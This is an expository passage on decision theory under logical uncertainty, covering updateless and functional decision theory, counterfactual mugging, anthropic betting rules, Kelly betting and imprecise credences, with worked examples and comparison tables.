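Another way to keep impossible worlds is to separate whether a statement is true from whether it has a proof. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski (2016) constructs a prior by choosing sentences at random and adding each one to a theory unless it conflicts with the earlier sentences. The test for conflict uses only elementary logic and some basic rules about provability. The credence in a sentence is the probability that the theory eventually includes it.

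Elementary logic alone doesn't rule out a digit of pi being both 3 and 4, so some of these theories contain both claims. Suppose the agent then proves in Peano arithmetic that exactly one of the ten possible values is correct. It updates on the fact that this statement has a proof, not on the statement itself. One of the rules about provability is that anything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, so after the update the credences in the ten values add up to 1.

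This indirect method lets the agent treat its own proofs the same way as those of any other computer using the same logic. Christiano had earlier described a paradox in which learning a theorem from another computer had a different effect from proving it oneself.

The method also makes a proof more like an observation. An impossible world might contain the false claims that the digit is even and that there is no proof that it is odd. When the agent finds the proof, it learns that it is not in that world, but an updateless agent can still give that world its original weight when choosing a policy. Nesov held that a proof, unlike a coin toss, reveals something about the collection of worlds, but Demski's prior treats both as evidence about which world in a fixed collection the agent is in. If nothing in the actual world depends on what happens in the impossible ones, the updateless agent will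 act as an agent that updates would.

Demski accepts that any prior over impossible worlds will include some nonsense. The construction doesn't guarantee that the agent's credences will become fully coherent as it proves more theorems. A long, unsuccessful search for a proof should make an agent less confident that one exists, but the construction doesn't show how to make that update. And a random theory in which the digit is even may contain almost any claim about what the agent does, unless it also includes the facts about the agent's program.

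One attempt to build an updateless agent used universal inductors, which give credences to complete assignments of truth and falsehood without assuming that any particular theory, such as Peano arithmetic, is correct. One part proves logical facts, and the other chooses the best policy for responding to them. The agent seems to have the right kind of uncertainty, because it doesn't know which theory describes its world.

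It fails in counterfactual mugging because a short program can generate the digits of pi. A sequence that matches pi for 999,999 digits and then differs takes a longer program, so a universal inductor gives it much less credence. The inductor can therefore predict the millionth digit without identifying the axioms as those of Peano arithmetic. Counterfactual mugging requires uncertainty about the result of a calculation, which is different from uncertainty about which axioms are true.

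### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT), which is closely related to UDT. Under FDT, an agent considers what would happen if FDT itself, understood as a mathematical function, recommended a different act. In his discussion of FDT, Schwarz questions whether an agent has to suppose anything impossible.

Schwarz doubts that an agent could assign probabilities while supposing that a theorem is false. The agent would presumably remain certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, but those axioms imply that the supposition is false, so its credences would no longer obey the laws of probability. It is also unclear how much else should change. If functional decision theory (FDT) gave different advice about one problem, it might do so about others too, and an agent could then choose an act because of the benefits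 of a different act in a different problem.

Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this situation. This is an ordinary contingent claim, because there could be agents who choose any of the available acts. The supposition need not contradict a theorem even if the agent has a complete copy of its own program. The agent can prove what that program does, but it is not a theorem that the agent runs that program. Schwarz doesn't think this makes FDT's advice correct. For example, he would still pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, even if being the kind of person who refuses would have made the blackmail less likely.

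In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent has to suppose that the copy is also a different kind of agent, because otherwise the copy's choice would stay the same. So it still has to decide which other agents the supposition covers, which is the old problem of who belongs to the correlated group. But it can consider the whole group choosing differently without supposing that any theorem is false.

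The same approach works for an agent that checks the digit. The predictor can ask what the agent does when its calculation shows an even digit, perhaps because of an error or the predictor's interference. This can happen even if the digit is odd, because a computer can display the wrong answer. Demski reports an argument from Garrabrant that uses this possibility. An agent asked for $100 can't be sure that it isn't in the predictor's simulation, where neither the request nor its own calculations show what the digit really is.

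Schwarz's suggestion doesn't do the same for the coin. If the digit is even, an agent deciding whether to pay can suppose that it is the kind of agent who pays or the kind who refuses, but the digit is even in both cases, and the $10,000 is available only if it is odd. To give the $10,000 any weight, the agent needs some other contingent fact, such as which digit the predictor picked or whether the agent is in a simulation. In the one-off version of Dai's problem, nobody picked the digit and there is no simulation. The paperclip maximizer can suppose that it is the kind of agent who hands over control, but to count the 10²⁰ paperclips it would also have to suppose that an odd digit is even.

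## Rules proposed in place of ordinary betting

An agent that can't describe an impossible world consistently still has to decide whether to bet on a theorem. In the earlier double-or-nothing bet, correlated agents each stake one unit on the same theorem at a credence of 0.9. If value is proportional to the total, betting has an expected value of 1.8 units per agent and refusing has a value of 1, so agents maximizing ordinary expected utility would bet.

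Instead of using this calculation, an agent could choose a policy using an earlier set of credences, base its odds on whom it cares about, or replace probabilities with weights of concern. It could also value wealth differently or use many probabilities at once.

### Choosing when to fix the prior

An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its logical prior. If that prior gives the theorem probability 0.9, the agent bets, just as an ordinary bettor would. Its policy can include "refuse if you find a refutation", because refusing in that case takes nothing away from the others. Updateless choice prevents double counting and lets the agent benefit from bargains such as logical counterfactual mugging, but it doesn't make the agent more cautious about a shared loss.

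The agent also has to decide when to fix its prior. Suppose it faces Nesov's mugging, in which it is asked for $100 if a digit of pi is even and can receive $10,000 if the digit is odd. On Monday its credence that the digit is even is one half. By Tuesday a calculation that will finish on Wednesday has raised this to 99.5%. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 by Monday's credences, but 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50 by Tuesday's. An agent that fixes its prior on Monday will therefore pay and one that waits until Tuesday will refuse, and each choice of when to fix the prior looks like a mistake by the other day's credences.

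Waiting can improve the agent's other decisions, because it may know too little at the start to choose a sensible policy for everything it could later learn. One compromise, called policy selection, is to reason briefly, choose a policy, and then reason for longer to carry it out. The agent still has to decide how long the first stage should last, since it needs enough time to understand what its policies would lead to but has to choose before it learns the digit.

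Sometimes the bargain itself sets a deadline. In one version of the mugging, nobody can calculate the digit until Tuesday, when everybody can. On Monday the predictor estimates the probability p that the agent will pay if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the predictor gives the agent $10 with probability p. If it is odd, the agent can choose whether to pay $1. If the agent is certain to pay and the predictor estimates p = 1, the arrangement is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50 to the agent by Monday's credences.

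The predictor in this version makes its forecast before it knows which answer is correct, so it never has to work out what would happen if a known fact were false. The agent must have fixed its prior by the time of the forecast. Fixing the prior helps only if the agent knows that a forecast is coming, and another predictor may already have made a forecast about a different digit.

### Soto's case against updatelessness

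Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that the difficulty over timing is part of a general trade-off. Learning a fact helps an agent whenever it needs that fact, but takes away bargains that depended on the agent not acting on it. An agent that could foresee every situation could get both benefits. For example, if the digit will be useful only on a television quiz, the agent can plan to calculate it there and then forget it. If only one mugging will ever depend on the digit, the agent can commit to paying in that case and use the digit everywhere else. But agents rarely know which situations they will face, or even which facts they could learn.

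Soto thinks the problem remains if the agent learns everything first and decides afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on all the facts, the agent has already updated on them, and if it doesn't, the agent is following a policy it chose in ignorance.

Other agents make the trade-off more dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver who goes straight gets 3 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve they get 2 each, and if they crash they each lose 10. A driver who waits to see what the other does will never crash, but anyone who knows this can commit to going straight and take the 3.

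Now suppose that each driver starts out 95% sure that the other will swerve. Going straight has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35, and swerving has one of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95. If both immediately commit to going straight, they crash. Thinking for longer might show each driver that the other is reasoning in the same way, but it might also let the other commit first. Each therefore has a reason to commit before thinking, a situation that Soto and others call a commitment race.

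In a comment on Soto's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because learning means responding to new information as the agent's past self would have wanted. He allows an exception when somebody punishes the agent specifically for knowing something, but thinks that whoever did so would usually end up worse off.

Soto accepts that updatelessness is exactly right for an agent that has a prior and wants only to maximize expected value according to it. But he expects such agents to do worse on average in practice in complex environments, because they can become trapped by a bad prior and because agents with different priors may fail to coordinate. These replies seem compatible. Yudkowsky's holds for an agent that can work out its best response to every possible discovery, while Soto is concerned with agents that have to commit before they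 can do this. An agent with logical uncertainty is always of the second kind to some extent.

In many intermediate positions, an agent updates on some kinds of information but not others. Soto worked with Abram Demski on a version that used logical inductors to represent an agent gradually learning mathematics. They hoped it would reconcile learning with the bargains, but it left open what the agent should update on. Soto also mentions unpublished results on updateless policies that are fairly easy to compute and do well in the long run. The results assume that the environment contains few facts that would be harmful to learn, which is the point in dispute.

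Expected utility itself is also open to doubt. The usual arguments for it show that an agent's separate decisions will conflict if the agent doesn't maximize expected utility. An agent that chooses one policy for its whole life makes only one decision, so this conflict can't arise. It could choose its policy by expected utility, but it could also use one of the more cautious rules described below.

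### Dropping probabilities of location

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right decision in cases like Sleeping Beauty without first settling what Beauty should believe. The only probabilities his agents use are those an outside observer would assign, such as one half for a fair coin. They combine these with what they value and how their decisions are linked. Decisions are linked when only some combinations of them are possible. For example, if two identical copies of an agent are in identical situations, one can't accept an offer that the other refuses.

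In his version of the problem, each time Beauty wakes she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total that her copies gain, she should pay up to £2/3, which is consistent with her price of £1/3 for a ticket on heads. If she cares about the average gain per copy, a coupon bought at price x is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should pay at most £1/2.

If she also averages over m other people, the copies' combined profit or loss is spread over 2 + m people on tails and 1 + m on heads. The average gain and loss are then equal at a price of 2(1 + m)/(4 + 3m). This break-even price is about 65 pence with ten other people and approaches £2/3 as m grows. Beauty's price therefore depends on how many other people she counts, even if they are strangers who never hear about the experiment.

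Selfishness is harder to define. Armstrong imagines two identical agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist on tails, but only one exists on heads, and each is equally likely to be that one. A "physically selfish" Beauty cares only about the body she has, so a heads world in which only Snow White exists doesn't affect her. At price x, the coupon is worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x to her, so she would pay up to £2/3. A "psychologically selfish" Beauty also cares about whichever agent exists on heads, because that agent has the same mind, so she would pay up to 50 pence.

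| What Beauty cares about | Most she should pay |
|---|---|
| A cause that can use any copy's money | 67p |
| The total well-being of everyone | 67p |
| The average well-being of her copies | 50p |
| The average for her copies and ten other people | 65p |
| Herself, defined by her body | 67p |
| Herself, defined by her mind | 50p |

Three principles support these prices. The first is that an agent can commit itself to a later decision unless its later self will forget the commitment or want something different. This is enough when Beauty can plan on Sunday and shares her goals with her copies. The second is that the history of a problem doesn't matter if the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. This extends the results to newly created copies, who have no earlier self to plan for them. The third is that agents should make the same decisions in two problems if the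 possible linked decisions and what each agent gets from them are the same. Armstrong needs this one only for selfish agents.

### Betting on a theorem with linked decisions

Armstrong's method extends to bets on theorems, although these examples are not his. In the opening example, where twice as many copies face the bet if the statement is true, an agent that cares about total gain breaks even at 18 to 1. An agent that cares about average gain per copy breaks even at 9 to 1, because the number of copies cancels out. In the double-or-nothing bet, the same number of agents bet whether or not the theorem is true, so both kinds of agent use odds of 9 to 1 and accept.

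In the bet with the 99% reliable calculator, the odds at which an agent breaks even can depend on which copies it includes in an average. An agent that cares about the total, or about the average over all the copies, breaks even at the correct odds of 99 to 1. If it cares only about the average among copies that saw "true", the number of those copies doesn't matter, because they all win the same amount if X is true and all lose the same amount if X is false. The agent then breaks even at its prior odds of 1 to 1, which don't take the calculator's answer into account.

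Extending the method to theorems also requires a substitute for the outside observer's probabilities. Everyone can agree that a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, but an outside observer with enough time to do the mathematics would give a theorem a probability of 1. The agent therefore has to use its own logical credences, which brings back the question of when to fix them.

A follower of CDT can object that linking decisions assumes evidential reasoning from the start, since Beauty's choice today doesn't cause her to make the same one tomorrow. Armstrong acknowledges this and replies that even followers of CDT would want to prescribe this behavior to other agents, including their own future copies. This is a good reply for an agent that can still make a commitment, but it is less persuasive for a selfish agent that already exists, has made no commitment and would prefer everyone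 else to follow the rule.

The principles also apply only to identical agents. For others, Armstrong proposes that an agent should accept any linking between their decisions that becomes true if both agents believe it, provided the other agent would do the same. Suppose two Beauties serve the same cause, and each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's color enough to value it at 5 pence more. If the coupon costs less than 67 pence or more than 72 pence, they will make the same choice if both believe they will. Between those prices, the same belief could lead one to buy and the other to refuse, so the linking fails. Armstrong concludes that neither will buy a coupon in that range.

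Agents with different goals may also disagree about which linking to accept. Armstrong leaves out this bargaining problem, and so presents the extension as a practical proposal rather than a complete account of what rational agents should do.

Under Armstrong's theory, an altruist should still accept extreme bets when the numbers are enormous. Suppose two theories of physics are equally likely, one implying a small universe and the other a large one. The small universe contains one philosopher who is considering a bet that the universe is large, and the large universe contains a trillion trillion such philosophers. If they are selfish in the psychological sense, each should bet at even odds. If they care about total well-being, each should risk up to a trillion trillion dollars to win one dollar. Armstrong says this is no stranger than using expected utility with huge payoffs and tiny probabilities.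 That is true, but it means his theory has the same problems with extreme stakes.

An agent's odds can also look like a prediction when they only reflect its values. Suppose one coupon pays if humanity survives, and another pays if an unrelated, equally likely event happens. A person who cares about average well-being will prefer the second coupon, because its prize may be shared among fewer people. If both events have a probability of one half and survival would make the total population ten times as large, the second coupon is worth 5.5 times as much to this person, and an observer might think they expected humanity to die out.

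### Weights of concern over worlds

Armstrong's agents still use probabilities for coins. A more radical proposal replaces all probabilities with a measure of how much the agent cares about each world. Wei Dai's version of updateless choice gives each possible world a weight that the agent never revises. Suppose a fair coin is tossed. On tails, one person wakes up in a red room. On heads, one copy wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake up in green rooms. Yudkowsky noticed that an agent following Dai's approach in a red room would act as though heads and tails were equally likely, and said it wasn't clear to him what the agent believed. If the weights measure how much the agent cares about each world, perhaps it doesn't need a belief about the coin at all.

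The *Summary of UDASSA* describes one way for the agent to get its weights, based partly on ideas from Dai. It uses the "universal distribution", in which the weight of a string of bits is the probability that a general-purpose computer will output it when running a random program. Patterns that a short program can produce therefore get more weight. UDASSA combines this with an assumption about which conscious moments one should expect to find oneself in. One can treat the weights as showing how real each moment is, or only how much one cares about it. Dai has suggested the name "universal measure of care" for the second view.

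Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, prefers the second view but doesn't see why he should care so much about mathematical simplicity. Giving more weight to moments that are easier to describe also has strange consequences. For example, a civilization could make its own lives more important by building the largest obelisk in the universe, because "next to the largest obelisk" is a short description. Matolcsi declines to care about this. He thinks a person who can choose their weights has no obligation to choose a formula that leads to absurd behavior.

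His proposal is called Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care, or OSAC. The agent cares about many collections of worlds and moments, and gives each one a weight, which is the most value the agent can get from that collection. Broad collections usually get more weight than narrow ones. Suppose 2% of an agent's concern is for all of space and time, with a small discount for later moments. Filling all of it with joy would achieve 2% of what the agent wants, even if there turned out to be a hundred times as many stars.

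Under OSAC, an agent's betting odds show how much of its influence is in worlds where a statement is true. Matolcsi gives an example with two physical theories, A and B, that seem equally plausible. Both imply a million worlds with different values of a physical constant. Under A, all of them can support life, but under B only one can. An agent that weighted the theories by how many inhabited worlds they imply would give B a probability of about one in a million.

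Matolcsi gives the collection of all inhabited worlds, under either theory, a weight of 0.5. He also gives the inhabited worlds of A and those of B separate weights of 0.05 each. Nearly all the inhabited worlds in the broad collection belong to A. If the agent can make a difference only in these collections, the share of its influence that depends on B is therefore

0.05 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.083.

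The agent should bet as if B had a probability of about 8%. If B had also correctly predicted the value of the constant in our world, the agent would bet as if B were almost certainly true, because its decision would be correlated with a millionth as many of the worlds in A.

Matolcsi allows separate weights here because the theories differ about something as fundamental as physical or even logical laws, but he would not allow them for an ordinary coin toss. It is unclear which case a theorem resembles. A deep theorem that determines what kinds of universe can exist may warrant its own collection, but a distant digit of pi seems much more like the coin toss.

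To apply OSAC to the double-or-nothing bet, suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to worlds where the theorem is true and 0.1 to worlds where it is false. (This example is not Matolcsi's.) Let f be the fraction of the greatest possible value that the correlated agents would achieve by refusing. If f is at most one half, betting gains 0.9f and loses 0.1f, so they should bet. If f is above one half, doubling their wealth takes them to the limit, so betting gains only 0.9(1 − f) and still loses 0.1f. They should refuse if f is greater than 0.9.

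The ceiling on value also limits the effect of extreme promises, as it did in Pascal's mugging. Matolcsi gives a particular religious claim a weight of about one in 20,000, and says a promise of infinite reward cannot make it count for more. He would also rather see life continue on Earth forever without spreading than take a one-in-a-million chance of humanity filling the universe.

A commenter asks what updating means for an agent that has no probabilities. Matolcsi answers that the agent can follow the policy "get a sword if you have seen many dragons, and otherwise don't". The agent cares about both worlds with dragons and worlds without them, and it uses what it sees to determine which part of the policy to carry out.

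The main objection, which Matolcsi raises himself, is that one can keep adjusting the weights until they give the desired answer. He thinks this flexibility is partly a virtue, because a moral framework should be able to accommodate our intuitions. He also reports that he has used OSAC to answer some puzzles he couldn't answer before, and he suggests testing whether different people who use it reach similar conclusions about new puzzles. Without such a test, the objection seems strong, because an agent that can choose its weights after seeing the bet can justify almost any odds, and Matolcsi describes many of his own numbers as made up.

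Averaging within collections also has consequences that Matolcsi finds uncomfortable. Even someone who cares only about reducing suffering could have a reason to fill empty planets with moderately happy people, because this would lower the average suffering among living beings, even though it wouldn't help anyone who is suffering. He accepts that such a person might avoid this conclusion by refusing to give separate weight to the worlds that contain life.

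### Kelly betting

Kelly betting, which the physicist John Kelly proposed in 1956, changes how much an agent stakes but leaves its probabilities the same. The agent maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, so doubling its wealth is as good as halving it is bad.

The arithmetic in this and the next four paragraphs is not from the literature. For the double-or-nothing bet, let f now be the fraction of its wealth that each agent stakes. Its expected log wealth is

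0.9 log(1 + f) + 0.1 log(1 − f).

Expected log wealth is highest when the fraction staked, f, satisfies 0.9/(1 + f) = 0.1/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.8. Each agent should therefore stake 80% of its one unit of wealth, leaving it with 1.8 units if the theorem is true and 0.2 if it is false. If all the agents bet on the same theorem, the answer is the same for any number of them, because pooling their wealth doesn't spread the risk.

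If the agents pool their wealth and bet on separate coins with the same 90% chance of winning, they can stake more. For two agents the best stake is 97.6% each, and for three it is 99.8%. As the number of agents grows, the stake approaches 100% but never reaches it, because they could still all lose.

An agent that values wealth by its logarithm and can stake only everything or nothing must refuse a bet at any odds unless its credence is exactly 1, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This applies even to a bet on 2 + 2 = 4. If the agent can stake part of its wealth, a credence one quadrillionth short of 1 makes it hold back two quadrillionths. Holding back so little is harmless, but refusing to bet everything on simple arithmetic seems excessive. Having nothing is arguably bad but not infinitely bad, so one can add a small constant to wealth before taking the logarithm. The agent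 will then risk everything if its credence is high enough.

The usual justification for Kelly betting involves a long series of bets. Suppose an agent starts with one unit and takes 20 independent double-or-nothing bets, each with a 90% chance of winning. If it stakes everything each time, its expected final wealth is about 127,000 units, but it has an 88% chance of ending with nothing. If it stakes the Kelly fraction, 80%, each time and wins 18 of the bets, it ends with about 1,570 units. As the number of bets grows, the average logarithmic growth per bet gets close to its expected value, which Kelly betting maximizes, so a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes some other fixed fraction.

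This justification doesn't apply to a single universal bet, because there is nothing to average out. Without a long series of bets, maximizing expected log wealth is the same as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. That is reasonable for an agent that values each doubling equally, as one commenter did with paperclips, but an agent that values every unit equally has no reason to do it. The economist Paul Samuelson raised a similar objection even to the usual argument for long series of bets, pointing out that almost certainly ending up richer is not the same as maximizing expected utility.

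A defender can reply that an agent may face many universal bets over its lifetime, each on a different theorem. If it needs the winnings from one bet to make the next, losing everything early would exclude it from the rest. It therefore has good reason to hold something back, provided its mistakes about different theorems are mostly independent. Soto similarly compares an updateless agent that stakes everything on its prior to someone who maximizes expected wealth, and suggests that agents that keep updating may survive longer, as Kelly bettors do. He adds that other agents might exploit the ones that update, so it is unclear which kind would do better.

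### Planning for the worst probability

The remaining rules do not use a single exact credence. An agent may have no good reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.85 as its credence in a theorem it has only partly checked. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a rule for agents with a set of probabilities. The agent calculates the expected utility of each act under every probability in the set and chooses the act whose lowest expected utility is highest.

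In the double-or-nothing bet, suppose the agent's credence in the theorem ranges from 0.8 to 0.95. At 0.8 the bet is worth 1.6 units, more than the 1 unit the agent keeps by refusing, so the agent bets. If the range runs from 0.4 to 0.95, the bet is worth 0.8 units at the lower end, so the agent refuses. The number of correlated agents multiplies the value of both options equally, so it doesn't affect the choice.

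Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds a theory of learning on a rule of this kind. An ordinary Bayesian agent needs at least one hypothesis that describes its whole environment, but the real world is too complicated to describe in full. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of it. For example, a hypothesis might fix every second bit in a sequence at 0 and leave the others open. The agent then chooses the policy that does best if the open bits turn out as badly as possible for it. It seems natural to leave difficult mathematical questions open in the same way.

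An agent that updates a set of probabilities often abandons a plan it had good reason to adopt. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by having the agent keep track of what its policy would have earned in the cases it has ruled out. Suppose an agent facing Nesov's mugging has a credence between 0.4 and 0.6 that the digit is even. The policy of paying then has an expected value of at least 0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $100 = $3,940. After seeing that the digit is even, the agent still counts the $4,000 from the odd case, so it pays. This learning rule therefore has the same effect as updateless choice and faces the same objection when the case the agent has ruled out was never possible.

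### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that rational agents cannot have imprecise credences. He describes an agent who is offered two bets on a statement H, one immediately after the other, and who knows from the start that both are coming.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 |

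Suppose the agent's credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. At 0.8, bet A has an expected value of −$5. At 0.1, bet B has an expected value of −$7.50. An agent that judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both and gives up the guaranteed $5 from taking them together. Any exact credence would make at least one of the bets worth taking.

The agent can avoid this by choosing a policy for both bets. Accepting both guarantees $5, while refusing both gives it nothing, so it accepts both. It doesn't need to commit itself in advance, because once it has accepted A, adding B turns a possible loss into a certain gain, and it can foresee this when offered A.

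Elga is skeptical of replies that rely on the agent's plans. Suppose one agent has refused A and another was never offered it. Both are now offered B, and they have the same money, beliefs and prospects. If the second agent may refuse B, it is hard to see why the first may not, but the first would then have thrown away $5 by refusing both bets. This is a serious problem for the view that an agent with imprecise credences may accept or refuse each bet as it likes. It is less serious for an agent that evaluates whole policies by their worst case, because that agent would have accepted A.

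The same issue arises among correlated agents, though Elga doesn't discuss it. Suppose H is a theorem, and half of the copies are offered only A and the other half only B. If each copy considers only its own bet, they all refuse, and each pair misses a $5 gain. If the copies care about the total and choose one policy for the whole group, they all accept. A worst-case rule for universal bets therefore has to apply to the group's policy, so the agent again has to know who belongs to the group.

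Choosing a policy doesn't explain where the set of probabilities comes from. An agent with a very wide set refuses almost every risk, while one with a narrow set behaves like an ordinary bettor. The rule also treats promises and threats differently. If the set includes a zero probability that a mugger will keep an enormous promise, the agent refuses to pay, however much he offers. If he instead threatens an enormous loss, the agent uses the highest probability in its set, and may pay even when most of the other probabilities are close to zero.

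### The double-or-nothing bet under each rule

The verdicts below assume a credence of 0.9 in the shared theorem, even odds, and agents that care about the total. They also treat value as proportional to wealth, except where a rule requires otherwise.

| Rule | If agents must stake everything or nothing | If they can stake any fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | Bet | Stake everything |
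| Updateless choice from a prior of 0.9 | Bet | Stake everything |
| Anthropic decision theory | Bet | Stake everything |
| Weights of concern, with limited value | Bet unless they already have over 90% of the possible value | Stake only as much as could still add value |
| Kelly betting | Refuse | Stake 80% |
| Worst-case rule | Bet if the lowest credence is above one half | Stake everything if the lowest credence is above one half |
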